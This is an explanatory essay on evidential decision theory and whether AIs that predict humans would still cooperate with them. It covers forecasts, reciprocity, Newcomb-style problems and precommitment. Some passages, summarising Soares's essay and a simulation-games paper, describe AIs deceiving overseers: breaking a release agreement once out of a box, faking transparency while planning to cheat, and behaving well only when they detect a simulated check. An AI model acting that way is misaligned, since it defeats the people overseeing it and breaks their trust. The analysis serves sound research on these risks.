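The postal worker's forecast also partly causes the outcome it predicts. Players who reason this way all defect if they are told that everyone will cooperate, which makes that forecast false, and they also defect if they are told that everyone will defect, which makes that one true. The forecast is therefore poor evidence of how they would have played without hearing it, and many of them may have arrived at the post office with a C on their postcards, as you did. Oesterheld thinks they could have avoided the bad outcome by committing to cooperate before they heard the forecast.

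An AI can forecast a human's choice without telling her the forecast, so her choice doesn't have to respond to it. The AI's forecast may also be much less accurate than the postal worker's.

### A forecast of one person

Suppose an AI plays the pay-1-give-3 game with a woman it has never met. As before, their choices come from the same reasoning with probability s, and otherwise she is as likely to pay as to keep her money. Before the AI chooses, it gets a forecast of her choice that is correct with probability r, whether she is going to pay or keep her money.

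The model also relies heavily on the assumption that, given what she does, the AI's own choice makes no difference to the chance that the forecast is right. This would be reasonable if, for example, the forecast were based on her past behaviour. Oesterheld puts no numbers on his argument, so the model and its figures go beyond his paper.

If s = 0.5 and the forecast is 90% accurate, then in 1,000 games where the AI pays, she pays in 750 and keeps in 250. The AI correctly forecasts payment in 675 of the 750 and wrongly forecasts it in 25 of the 250. So when the AI forecasts that she will pay and then pays, she pays in 675 of 700 games, or 96%.

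In 1,000 games where the AI keeps, she pays in only 250. The AI correctly forecasts payment in 225 of these and wrongly forecasts it in 75 of the other 750. So when the AI keeps after forecasting payment, she pays in 225 of 300 games, or 75%.

d is now 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21, down from 0.5. Paying has an expected value of 3 × 0.96 − 1 ≈ 1.89, while keeping has an expected value of 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. An EDT agent keeps the money.

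If the AI forecasts that she will keep the money, the probability that she pays is 25% if the AI pays and about 4% if it keeps. The difference, d, is again 0.21, and the AI still keeps the money.

With letters in place of the numbers, and a forecast that she will pay, the two probabilities are

P(she pays given that the AI pays) = r(1 + s) / [r(1 + s) + (1 − r)(1 − s)]

P(she pays given that the AI keeps) = r(1 − s) / [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 + s)]

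and subtracting gives

d = 4r(1 − r)s / [1 − s²(2r − 1)²]

At r = 0.5 the forecast is no better than a coin toss, and d equals s, as it did without a forecast. The table gives d for several other cases. The last column shows the forecast accuracy at which d falls to one third and cooperation stops being worthwhile.

| s | No forecast | 70% accurate | 90% accurate | 99% accurate | Cooperation stops paying at |
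|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no accuracy below 100% |

Even at s = 0.5, a forecast that is right 70% of the time doesn't stop the AI from paying, even if the forecast is that she will keep. In that case, the AI estimates that she has a 56% chance of paying if it pays and a 12.5% chance if it keeps, so paying still looks better.

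The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. If giving up 1 brought the other side 10 instead of 3, an AI with s = 0.5 would keep cooperating until its forecast was about 96% accurate. If it brought the other side 100, the threshold would be 99.6%.

### Accuracy against similarity

A 90% forecast ends cooperation in the top row of the table but leaves most of d intact in the next row, because the AI's own choice works like a second forecast of her choice. At s = 0.5 the two choices match 75% of the time, so the 90% forecast is much more accurate. At s = 0.9 they match 95% of the time, and the AI's own choice is the better guide.

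Suppose the AI has forecast that she will pay, and it considers keeping. If it keeps, there are two explanations. Either the forecast was wrong and she will keep too, or the forecast was right and the two of them differ. When both kinds of error are rare, the AI should divide its belief between these explanations in proportion to how often each error happens. If it pays, nothing needs explaining, and she almost certainly pays. This gives a rule of thumb:

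d ≈ forecast error rate / (forecast error rate + rate at which the choices fail to match)

At s = 0.9 the choices differ 5% of the time, so a forecast that is wrong 10% of the time leaves d at about 10/15, or 0.67. In the pay-1-give-3 game, cooperation remains the better choice as long as the forecast's error rate is more than half the rate at which the choices differ. At s = 1 the choices always match, so if the AI keeps, the forecast must have been wrong, however good its record is. An imperfect forecast therefore doesn't reduce d at all.

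Whether prediction removes the evidence therefore also depends on how closely the AI's choices match people's. An AI could predict people much better than any human psychologist and still have an evidential reason to cooperate with them, if its own choices matched theirs even more reliably than its predictions did.

Similarity this strong seems unlikely between an AI and a human, though. Oesterheld doubts that it is common in practice. Even if he received a letter like the one in his game, he would not regard his own decision as settling what the others did. The bottom rows of the table fit copies of one program much better than they fit an AI and a person. If s between an AI and a typical human is 0.5 or less, a forecast with accuracy in the low eighties is enough to end cooperation at these payoffs.

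Having a forecast may also make the AI less like the human. Oesterheld points out that an act done for a particular reason is no evidence of what people without that reason will do. A woman who bandages her bleeding arm shouldn't expect people with uninjured arms to reach for bandages. Similarly, an AI that keeps its money because of a forecast is acting on a reason that a human without a forecast doesn't have, which lowers s and therefore d.

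### When a forecast raises d

How often the woman pays when she isn't sharing the AI's reasoning affects d only when there is a forecast. Suppose she pays 90% of the time in those cases instead of half the time. With s = 0.5, d is still 0.5 before the forecast.

If the AI now gets a 90% accurate forecast that she will pay, d drops to 0.11. The AI already expected her to be generous and the forecast supports that, so its own choice can't add much. If the forecast is that she will keep, d rises to about 0.6. This forecast conflicts with what the AI had expected, so the AI is quite unsure what she will do, and its own choice becomes stronger evidence. The AI puts the chance that she pays at 68% if it pays and 8% if it keeps.

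So this AI pays when it forecasts that she will keep her money, and keeps its own when it forecasts that she will pay. This happens only when its forecasts are moderately accurate. A 99% accurate forecast that she will keep lowers d to 0.15, and the AI then keeps its money whichever choice it forecasts.

### Learning how she thinks

Information about a person doesn't always reduce d on average. Finnveden shows that if a piece of evidence is equally likely whatever the agent does, then d may rise or fall depending on what the agent learns, but its expected value stays the same.

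For example, suppose the AI can find out whether the woman shares its reasoning in this game, but not what that reasoning will conclude. At s = 0.5, each answer is equally likely. If she shares it, d becomes 1 and the AI should pay, and if she doesn't, d becomes 0 and the AI should keep the money. The average of d is still 0.5, but the AI saves money by not paying people whose choices have nothing to do with its own.

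The AI's forecast of her choice fails Finnveden's condition because the forecast is connected with the AI's own choice. Both are connected with hers. At s = 0.5 and 90% accuracy, the AI should expect to have forecast that she would pay in 70% of the games where it pays, but in only 30% of the games where it keeps. This connection reduces d to 0.21, whether the AI forecasts that she will pay or keep.

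An AI could thus learn a lot about human psychology without losing evidential influence on average, provided it learned how people reason about such games but did not work out what they will do. This might be hard to arrange, because once the AI knows exactly how a person reasons, it may need only a little more thought to predict that person's choice.

### Certain of her choice, and certain of matching it

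The bottom row of the table leaves out a 100% accurate forecast. If r = 1 and s is below 1, d is 0. If s = 1 and r is below 1, d is 1. If both are 1, the formula for d gives 0/0.

The AI knows for certain that she will pay and that it will do whatever she does, so it knows that it will pay too. To calculate d, it needs the probability that she pays given that it keeps. But it has given keeping a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. EDT can't compare the two acts, because only paying has an expected value.

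*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers this problem for two perfectly rational players, Alice and Bob. Alice knows everything that Bob knows and how he reasons, so it seems she should know his decision in advance. But if she also knows that his decision will be the same as hers, she already knows her own and has nothing left to decide. The essay also describes a case where each player plans to do the opposite of what they predict the other will do, so neither can make a correct prediction.

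The essay's answer is that nobody can have the unlimited reasoning power that such players would need. A real Alice is still working out what to do, so she doesn't yet know what Bob will do either. She knows only that they will make the same choice, which is enough for her to cooperate. This is a good answer when Alice can learn Bob's decision only by reasoning it through herself. It doesn't cover cases where someone else tells her, such as a postal worker who has read Bob's card.

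In an example from Oesterheld, a perfect predictor tells you that the 100th digit of π is 7 if you are about to raise your arm and 1 if you are not. As long as you don't know the digit, raising your arm would be conclusive evidence that it is 7. Oesterheld notes that raising your arm no longer provides this evidence once you know the digit. But if you look it up, find a 7, and still trust the predictor completely, you have to conclude that you are going to raise your arm. If you feel perfectly able to leave it by your side, you have some doubt about the predictor.

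As long as the AI regards keeping the money as a real possibility, it can't be certain either that both the forecast is right and the choices will match. It has to doubt at least one of these, and its choice depends on which it doubts more. Suppose the choices fail to match one time in a thousand. If the forecast is also wrong one time in a thousand, d is 0.5 and the AI pays. If the forecast is wrong one time in ten thousand, d is about 0.09 and the AI keeps the money. An AI would need a huge amount of data to tell these two cases apart, so near the limit EDT's recommendation depends on a comparison that the AI may have no good way to make.

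### Forecasting others by consulting oneself

The figures so far rest on the assumption that the forecast's errors are independent of the AI's choice. That assumption fails if the AI predicts people by asking what it would do in their place. Its forecast is then partly a prediction of its own behavior, and accuracy alone no longer determines d.

Suppose the AI makes a quick guess about its own choice and uses that as its forecast of hers. With s = 0.5, their choices match 75% of the time. If the AI's guess about itself is right 90% of the time, its forecast of her is right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. An independent 70% forecast would reduce d to 0.44, but this one leaves it at 0.5, because it contains no information about her beyond the AI's guess about itself. If the AI forecasts that she will pay and then keeps, it learns that its guess about itself was wrong. It then has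 no reason to believe the forecast, and should expect the same of her as it would have without one.

The effect can also go the other way. Suppose the AI and the woman share a first reaction to the game, and each either follows it or departs from it for private reasons. She follows it 90% of the time and the AI about 81% of the time, so their choices match 75% of the time, as before. If the AI uses its own first reaction to forecast her choice, it is right 90% of the time. An independent forecast with the same accuracy would leave d at 0.21, but here d is 0. The first reaction contains everything the two have in common, so if the AI departs from it, it does so for reasons she doesn't share, and its departure gives it no evidence about her choice. The tickle defence relies on the same structure, where the gum chewer's urge plays the role of the first reaction.

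When an AI departs from its own forecast of a similar person, it matters a lot whether that person would depart for the same reason. An AI might find that it is inclined to pay, conclude that the person will pay too, and then decide to keep its money. Oesterheld describes a player called Dennis who tries something similar. Dennis would like the rational policy to be that everyone cooperates unless their name is Dennis. But a player called Dana has just as much reason to make an exception for herself, so if Dennis defects on these grounds, he should expect people who think like him to defect too.

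An AI with records of enough past games can check this by looking at those in which it departed from its own forecast. Suppose s = 0.5 and the forecast is 90% accurate. If the forecast's errors were independent of the AI's choice, the humans in those games would also have departed from the forecast about 25% of the time. If the AI had been departing for private reasons, they would have done so only 10% of the time.

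## Humans whose choice depends on what they expect the AI to do

So far, the woman in the pay-1-give-3 game has had no opinion about the AI. Suppose she now tries to predict its choice and lets her own choice depend on that prediction. The AI's payment can then be evidence that she pays, even if they think nothing alike. If the AI predicts people well, this link through her prediction may or may not remain, depending on exactly what the AI predicts.

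### Understanding and similarity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes the two kinds of link with a story about a wormhole. Two civilisations see each other through it for one day and will never meet again. One person from each plays a prisoner's dilemma with the other. Cooperating gives the player a 1% risk of dying, while defecting gives the other player a 2% risk instead.

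Christiano lists three reasons to cooperate anyway. I might care whether the other player lives. I might think like the other player, so that my choice is evidence of theirs. The third reason, which he calls reciprocity, is that the other player might understand me well enough to predict my choice, and might cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate.

He measures all three on the same scale. K is how much I value the other player's survival compared with my own, C is the evidential influence from our similarity, and R is the influence from the other player's forecast of me. Cooperating means taking on a 1% risk to spare the other player a 2% risk, so I should cooperate when K + C + R is above 0.5. If K is 0.2, C is 0.1 and R is 0.25, the total is 0.55, which is enough even though none of the three is enough alone. An AI's forecast of the other player's choice can reduce C and R,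 but not K.

Reciprocity works like a trade. I will give you a toaster if you give me a dollar, and I have this policy because I expect it to get me the dollar. In the wormhole game, neither player can see the other's choice, so each relies on a prediction. Christiano notes that an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) has this reason to cooperate only if the other player predicts by running a simulation so detailed that the agent might be inside it. The agent's choice could then cause the other player to cooperate.

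### How good her forecast has to be

In the pay-1-give-3 game, suppose the woman pays exactly when she forecasts that the AI will pay. Her forecast is right with probability q, whichever choice the AI makes. Then

P(she pays given that the AI pays) = q

P(she pays given that the AI keeps) = 1 − q

and so d = 2q − 1. An EDT agent pays when d is above one third, which means q must be above two thirds. With q = 0.8, paying is worth 1.4 and keeping is worth 0.6, the same as with a partner who is 80% likely to choose as the AI does. But here the AI and the woman need have nothing in common.

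For other payoffs, where cooperating costs c and gives the other side b, the condition is

q > 1/2 + c/(2b)

If giving up 1 brings the other side 10, the human's forecast of the AI's choice needs to be right just over 55% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, with a thousand dollars at stake against a million, the threshold is 50.05%.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the AI can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 from defecting.

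The programmers have to act on their prediction. If only a fraction t of people follow the reciprocal rule and the rest ignore their predictions, d shrinks to t(2q − 1). If half of people follow the rule, the AI pays in the pay-1-give-3 game only when q is above five sixths. If fewer than a third follow it, the AI doesn't pay even when predictions are perfectly accurate.

A person's good track record at predicting AIs can also be misleading. If 95% of AIs pay, a woman who expects every AI to pay is right 95% of the time. But she would have been just as willing to pay an AI that keeps its money, so d is 0. The relevant measure is how much more often she expects payment from an AI that pays than from one that doesn't.

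### When she knows only what kind of AI it is

People may understand AI systems in general much better than they understand the particular AI they are dealing with. Christiano thinks cooperation can still be possible even then, if the AI cares about more than its own payoff.

Suppose there are 100 AI systems that the woman can't tell apart. Each plays with someone like her, who pays with a probability equal to the share of the 100 systems that pay. One system's decision to pay changes this share by only 0.01, so a selfish system keeps its money. But a system that cares equally about all 100 should also count the benefit to the others. Paying loses it 1 and raises each system's chance of receiving 3 by 0.01, for a total expected gain of 3.

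Similarity between the AI systems can also strengthen the evidence one system's choice gives about the humans' choices, because the humans act on forecasts of what the systems will do. If one system's choice has an evidential influence of 0.4 on each of the other 99, its paying raises the expected share of systems that pay by about 0.41, which is enough for even a selfish system to pay.

These figures rest on the assumption that people are right, at least on average, about what AI systems do. Christiano regards his version of this assumption as the shakiest part of the argument. The AI must also not already know what people believe about systems like it. If it has read their estimate that 30% of such systems pay, its own choice is no evidence that the estimate is higher.

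### Her rule and her act

Cooperation is more profitable for an AI that can predict which people follow the reciprocal rule. Suppose half of people follow it, forecasting the AI's choice with 90% accuracy. If the AI can't tell who they are, d is 0.4 for everyone, and paying is worth 0.2 more per game than keeping. If it can tell, it pays only the people who reciprocate. With them, d is 0.8 and paying is worth 1.4 more than keeping, or 0.7 per game averaged over everyone.

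However, the AI's own choice gives it less evidence about a woman's choice if it can predict what her rule has already led her to do. If her forecast of the AI is 80% accurate, d starts at 0.6. Suppose the AI then gets a 90% accurate forecast of her choice, and the errors in the two forecasts are unrelated. The arithmetic is then the same as for two players who think alike, with 2q − 1 in place of s. d falls to 0.28, and an EDT agent keeps the money whichever choice it has forecast. At these payoffs, an EDT agent stops cooperating when its forecast is about 87% accurate.

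This costs the AI money. If it always pays, it wins 1.4 per game on average. If it looks first and therefore always keeps, she still predicts it correctly 80% of the time, so it wins only 0.6. The more accurately she predicts the AI, the more it loses by looking first. If she were never wrong, it would win 2 per game by paying without looking and nothing if it looked first.

An EDT agent that has already looked can accept all this, including that agents who don't look do better, and still keep the money, because it is no longer one of those agents.

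### The forecast depends on itself

If a human pays when she expects the AI to pay, the AI has to work out what she expects in order to predict her choice. If her expectations are any good, they depend on what the AI is going to do, which depends on what it finds out about her.

Whether this circle causes trouble depends on how she makes her forecast. She might look up the AI's last ten games and expect it to pay if it paid in at least eight of them. The AI can look up the same games, so it can work out her choice without considering its own. Then d is 0, because the records screen off its present choice from hers. The AI may still have a reason to pay, since the next person will see today's game in the records. But that is an effect of paying, so a CDT agent would care about it too.

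If she instead reasons accurately about what the AI will do today, the AI can't work out her choice without also working out its own. If neither of them ever makes a mistake, the possible outcomes depend on how the AI responds to its forecast of her choice.

| How the AI responds to its forecast of her | Outcomes in which both forecasts are right |
|---|---|
| It pays whatever it forecasts | Both pay |
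| It keeps whatever it forecasts | Both keep |
| It pays if it forecasts that she will pay | Both pay, or both keep |
| It pays if it forecasts that she will keep | None |

The second row covers an EDT agent with a perfect forecast. The fourth row shows that two perfect forecasters can't always coexist. If the AI keeps its money because it forecasts that the human will pay, she would foresee this and keep her own money, making the AI's forecast wrong.

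In the third row, each player does what it expects the other to do. Christiano calls this logical tit for tat. In ordinary tit for tat, a player copies the other's last move. Here I copy what I predict you will do, which depends on what you predict I will do, and so on. Cooperation and defection are both stable, and the rule doesn't determine which one the players end up with.

### Agent simulates predictor

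The second row of the table is a problem for an agent that is much more powerful than the person trying to predict it. Gary Drescher described this problem in April 2010, using Newcomb's boxes, and Vladimir Slepnev published it on the forum LessWrong in *Example decision theory problem* (2011). In a comment there, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others, who had already discussed prisoner's dilemmas with the same difficulty.

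In Drescher's version, the predictor knows only the agent's decision theory and how much computing power the agent has, and doesn't simulate the agent in detail. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor completely, so it can work out whether the opaque box is full. It then remains certain of the answer whichever boxes it considers taking, so it takes both.

The predictor can foresee, without simulating anything, that the agent will simulate it and take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly works out that this box is empty, takes both, and gets a thousand dollars, whereas an agent too weak to simulate the predictor might have got a million.

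The same thing can happen to an AI playing the pay-1-give-3 game. The woman may understand very little about how the AI works, but if she knows it will find out her choice and then do whatever is best given that choice, she can tell that it will keep its money. So she keeps hers, and both players win nothing even though both forecasts are correct.

She can forecast defection more easily than cooperation here. Knowing that the AI can predict her and will take advantage is enough for her to expect it to keep, but to expect it to pay, she needs some reason to believe that it won't take advantage even though it could. Someone who knows only that an AI is clever will more easily find a reason to expect it to keep.

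### Knowing the verdict or trusting the predictor

The LessWrong post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes the problem precise by having both sides search for mathematical proofs. They use two systems of axioms: Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers, and ZFC, a set theory that is stronger. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements about numbers, but Peano arithmetic can't prove the same about ZFC.

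The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then for a proof that one leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take one box.

In the first case the predictor searches through all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches only proofs in ZFC up to a certain length. The agent can't carry out the predictor's whole search, but it can prove that the predictor's axioms are sound. This gives it a short proof that it will take one box if and only if the predictor can prove that it will. Taking one box therefore leads to a million dollars. The agent finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box, which the predictor has filled.

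The second case swaps the axioms and the limit on length, so the predictor uses ZFC but searches only short proofs, while the agent uses Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can replay the predictor's entire search and learn the result. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to 1,001,000 dollars. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to 1,000 dollars, and it can't prove that any choice leads to more. It takes both boxes either way. The predictor proves this in advance and leaves the box empty.

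In the first case, the agent knows that the prediction depends on its choice but doesn't know what the prediction is. In the second, it knows the prediction but has no proof that the predictor is reliable. This is very close to the difference between knowing the rule a woman follows and knowing what she does. So an agent can predict and still cooperate, since the agent in the first case knows enough about its predictor to get the million.

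### Proposed ways out

One proposal is for the agent to look first for a short proof that the prediction will match its choice, and to act on that proof before it has computed enough to learn the prediction itself. An AI playing with a reciprocating human could similarly choose as soon as it understood her rule, but this works only if it learns the rule before it predicts her choice. The order in which an AI happens to think of things seems a poor basis for a theory of rational choice, unless the theory also explains why that order is the right one.

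The agent could also finish the simulation and ignore the result. It might prove that agents who use the result get only a thousand dollars. But under the decision theories that Drescher had in mind, an agent must use everything it has worked out, so it has no way to act on such a proof. Updateless choice is an attempt to provide one, though it has to cover facts that an agent computes as well as facts that it observes.

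Some readers of Slepnev's post rejected the problem instead. One argued that a predictor should be allowed to respond to what an agent would do in each situation, but not to the theory that produced its behavior. Another thought the problem contradicted itself, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice while the agent treats the prediction as fixed. This second objection seems mistaken, since the predictor foresees the choice correctly and the agent correctly believes that the box is empty. Oddly, the agent does so badly without having any false beliefs.

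A commenter on the post about proofs suggested that taking both boxes may be right in the second case, where the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter was still worried that the agent proves that taking one box would get it nothing and fails to prove that it would get a million. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists later posts that continue the argument, including one on whether the problem is fair to the agent.

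### Ordinary game theory with a simulator

Drescher's agent loses money under a particular kind of decision theory, but a player can lose by predicting another even in standard game theory. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. The intended case is people simulating an AI whose code they can run, but the results apply equally to an AI that simulates a person.

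In one of their games, two players choose as follows. The AI is the simulator here, and its winnings come first.

| | The human chooses left | The human chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| The AI chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the AI can't simulate the human, she chooses left, which is better for her whatever the AI does. The AI responds with down, and wins 2 to her 1. But if the AI always simulates her first, her choice affects what it does. If she chooses left, it will choose down and she will win 1, but if she chooses right, it will choose up and she will win 2. So she chooses right, and the AI's winnings drop from 2 to 1.

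Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the simulator receives a bonus for simulating and so always does it. The simulated player becomes the leader, who commits to a move first, and the simulator can only respond. Following can be better or worse than leading, depending on the game. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, for example, only the simulator can benefit.

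In the prisoner's dilemma, simulation changes nothing, since the simulator's best response is to defect whatever it learns. Kovařík and colleagues assume in their model that the simulator always gives its best response to what it sees, which rules out rewarding a person for cooperating. They mention this assumption as a limit on their results.

Simulation does create cooperation when a person uses it to check an AI. In the paper's main example, Alice has 100,000 dollars in savings and is considering letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI is honest, she and Bobble each gain 25,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes 150,000 and she loses her savings. If she can't check the AI, she expects it to cheat and turns it down.

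Bobble then shares some of the code, and for 7,000 dollars Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn whether it will cheat. In one equilibrium, she still walks away. In the other, she simulates the AI five times out of six and trusts it without simulating the rest of the time, and the AI cheats 7% of the time. Alice then gains 16,250 dollars on average and Bobble gains 25,000. If simulating cost only 1,000 dollars, she would simulate just as often, but the AI would cheat only 1% of the time.

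The example assumes that the AI can't tell whether Alice has simulated it, or can't act on that knowledge. An AI that predicts people well might foresee when she is going to check. If it could, but had to behave the same way in the simulation as afterwards, it would be honest whenever she was going to check and cheat whenever she wasn't. Knowing this, she would check every time and gain 18,000 dollars, which is more than before. But if the AI can also recognise when it is being simulated and behave well only then, she learns nothing from the check and walks away again. The AI's ability to defeat the check therefore threatens their cooperation more than its ability to predict that she will make one.

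### Whether the human's choice really depends on the AI's

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Nate Soares argues that humans are very unlikely to have this kind of link with a powerful AI. He is responding to a hope about logical decision theories, the family that includes functional decision theory. Some people expect agents that use these theories to be friendly to one another, and so hope that an AI with alien goals would leave humanity a share of the universe.

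Soares replies that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's behavior depends on its choice. If someone fills the box without predicting its choice, the agent takes both. It also defects against a rock labeled "cooperate" if it doesn't expect other players to judge it by how it treats rocks.

Soares imagines an AI that wants only paperclips, in a box that a human can open. They could agree that she will let it out and it will give humanity half of the universe. (He thinks a real AI of this kind would manipulate its way out, but he sets this aside.) Once the AI is out, it can consider whether she would still have opened the box if it had been going to break the agreement. If so, it loses nothing by breaking the agreement and gets twice as many paperclips.

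She might look at the AI, decide there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and open the box because a quarter of the universe in expectation is better than any alternative. Soares says this is fatal, because the same reasoning would lead her to release every treacherous AI that looks the same to her. Her decision has to depend on what this particular AI would do.

Suppose she opens the box with probability q if the AI would share and 1 − q if it wouldn't. An AI that would share gets half the universe with probability q, and one that wouldn't gets all of it with probability 1 − q. Sharing is better when q/2 is more than 1 − q, so her choice must depend on the AI's strongly enough that q is again above two thirds.

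Even this is enough only for an AI that evaluates its policy without taking into account that it is already out of the box. An agent using functional decision theory does this, but an EDT agent doesn't. Once out, the EDT agent knows that she opened the box, so sharing can't be evidence that she did, and it keeps everything however well she understood it.

Whether she could reach two thirds depends on how well she can tell an AI that would share from one that only appears to. The AI has a reason to make itself easy to understand if it really would share. But Soares points out that it has an even stronger reason to appear easy to understand while planning to cheat. It might leave a few obscure parts in its mind that she would dismiss as unimportant, but that a more capable mind would recognise as a sign of how it treats people who can't read them. It could then cooperate with the more capable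 minds and cheat her. Soares adds that anyone who could see through this would probably know enough to build an AI that shares human goals, and so would have no need to bargain.

This argument is strongest when the AI would have to share half of the universe. A commenter on the essay objects that it doesn't rule out a tiny share, such as a millionth or a trillionth. The less the AI has to give up, the less her decision has to depend on its intentions. For the AI to have reason to share a fraction x, her probability of releasing an AI that shares needs to exceed her probability of releasing one that doesn't by only about x times the probability of release.

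Soares considers a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. He thinks that a superintelligence could, for example by studying brain scans and records of how a person examined it, become confident enough even by this standard that her decision wasn't sensitive to its intentions. If she looked in entirely the wrong place, there will be evidence of it. So the AI's skill at predicting people could end cooperation by revealing either what they did or that they never followed a reciprocal rule. It is much less clear whether the AI could become that confident about someone who looked in roughly the right place, and Soares gives no example of this.

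### Wei Dai's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped edit the essay, said in the discussion below it that such agents coordinate well with each other "(and not so with us)". On this view, they can verify one another's reasoning and humans can't. Wei Dai, whose earlier work led to Drescher's problem, objected that Yudkowsky used to hold a view that implied the opposite.

They had earlier disagreed about whether intelligence can be a disadvantage. Dai imagined a long series of prisoner's dilemmas between randomly matched players, with half of the results published and half kept secret. Players normally cooperate with anyone in good standing, and a player caught defecting against someone in good standing loses their own. But a few clever players can predict which results will stay secret and defect in those rounds.

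Suppose everybody knows who the clever players are. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection is worth 0. If only one player defects, he gets 3 and the player who cooperated loses 10. An ordinary player who meets a clever one faces defection half the time. Defecting gets her 10 more than cooperating would when the clever player defects, and 1 more when he cooperates, so she gains 5.5 on average in the current round. Depending on how much they value the future, ordinary players may do best to treat every clever player as a cheat from the start. In that case, the clever players end up worse off than everyone else because they can predict.

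Yudkowsky had replied that clever players would realize that ordinary players will anticipate their decisions, and would therefore cooperate even in secret rounds. He thought Dai had assumed that clever players must reason causally. Dai answered that this argument works only if the ordinary players can simulate the clever ones. If they can't, their beliefs about the clever players don't depend on what the clever players decide, so the clever players should defect in secret.

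In the discussion under Soares's essay, Dai wrote that Yudkowsky's earlier reply seemed to imply that if ordinary players can cooperate with clever ones in this way, humans should be able to cooperate with a superintelligence in a one-shot dilemma. Humans would cooperate by building it, and it would cooperate by treating them well.

Yudkowsky answered that by ordinary players he meant ones who couldn't predict which rounds were secret but could otherwise simulate everyone faithfully, not players as limited as humans. Dai pointed out that in the old discussion Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai himself, who is human. Another commenter replied that Dai's conclusion would follow only if people built the superintelligence on condition that it would cooperate, and that if they are going to build it anyway, they are in the position of the rock.

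Dai didn't claim that humans can meet this condition. He thought the early Yudkowsky had been too optimistic about how well people could predict such an AI. So by the end, the two disagreed mostly about what Yudkowsky had once believed. The same commenter thought that if people could reliably predict which AI systems would reward them for being built, and could build those, such a system would be willing to trade. But he suspected that predicting this might be harder than giving an AI human values directly.

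## An AI that could commit itself before it learns what humans do

An EDT agent that has forecast a person's choice often keeps its money, even though it would have won more without the forecast. It could avoid this loss by making a binding decision before it forecasts.

In *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, Oesterheld asks whether people who help distant agents on evidential grounds should also help superintelligent AIs. They have reason to do so only if their helping is evidence that such AIs help in return. One reason for doubt is that human minds may correlate much less with designed AIs than with other evolved minds. Another is that a superintelligent AI may already know in great detail how humans behave, in which case it doesn't need to cooperate to make their cooperation more likely.

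Oesterheld answers this second doubt by arguing that an AI will probably think about superrationality before it knows enough evolutionary psychology to work out what fraction of humans across the universe cooperate. He argues that it should commit itself to cooperating before it knows this, because doing so is evidence that other agents make similar commitments. It will then cooperate whatever it later learns about them. He concludes that people should try to cooperate with AIs.

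### Why an early commitment can be worth making

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from 2009, shows how a commitment can be valuable before some information arrives and costly afterwards. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you 10,000 dollars, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth

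0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Once an EDT agent has seen the coin land tails, it refuses to pay the 100 dollars, because paying would only lose it money and can't be evidence that the coin landed heads. But before the toss, the same agent would gladly have committed itself to pay.

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent can see what both boxes contain, is closer to the position of an AI with a forecast. In the version MacDermott and colleagues describe, the predictor puts money in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing the money in it, and otherwise leaves it empty. An EDT agent takes one box in the ordinary problem but both boxes here, because it already knows what they contain.

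Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Agents who always take both boxes find the million once in a hundred games and win $11,000 on average. Agents who have committed to leaving the thousand whenever they see the million win about $990,000 on average.

In the pay-1-give-3 game, suppose again that s is 0.5 and the AI will get a 90% accurate forecast of the woman's choice. If it commits to paying before the forecast, it can expect 3 × 0.75 − 1 = 1.25. If it commits to keeping, it can expect 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so committing to pay is worth 0.5 more. After the forecast, d is only 0.21, and paying is worth about 0.36 less than keeping.

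Committing to pay looks good beforehand, even though paying will look bad after either forecast, because the commitment is also good news about the forecast. An AI that commits to paying has a 70% chance of forecasting that she will pay, compared with 30% for an AI that commits to keeping. To an AI that keeps, the favourable forecast is worth 2.14 more than the unfavourable one, so the extra 40 percentage points are worth about 0.86. Paying then loses 0.36 after either forecast, which leaves a gain of about 0.5. An AI that waits for the forecast can no longer get the 0.86, so it would only lose 0.36 by paying.

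The value of committing doesn't depend on how accurate the forecast will be. Committing beforehand is worth 0.5 even if the forecast will be perfect, in which case giving up 1 afterwards looks like a pure loss.

### The commitment itself has to be evidence

These figures assume that the AI's commitment is as strong evidence about the woman's choice as an ordinary decision to pay would have been. If it isn't, d has to be recalculated as the probability that she pays given that the AI commits to paying, minus the probability that she pays given that it doesn't commit. Committing is worth 3d − 1, so it makes sense only if the new d is above one third.

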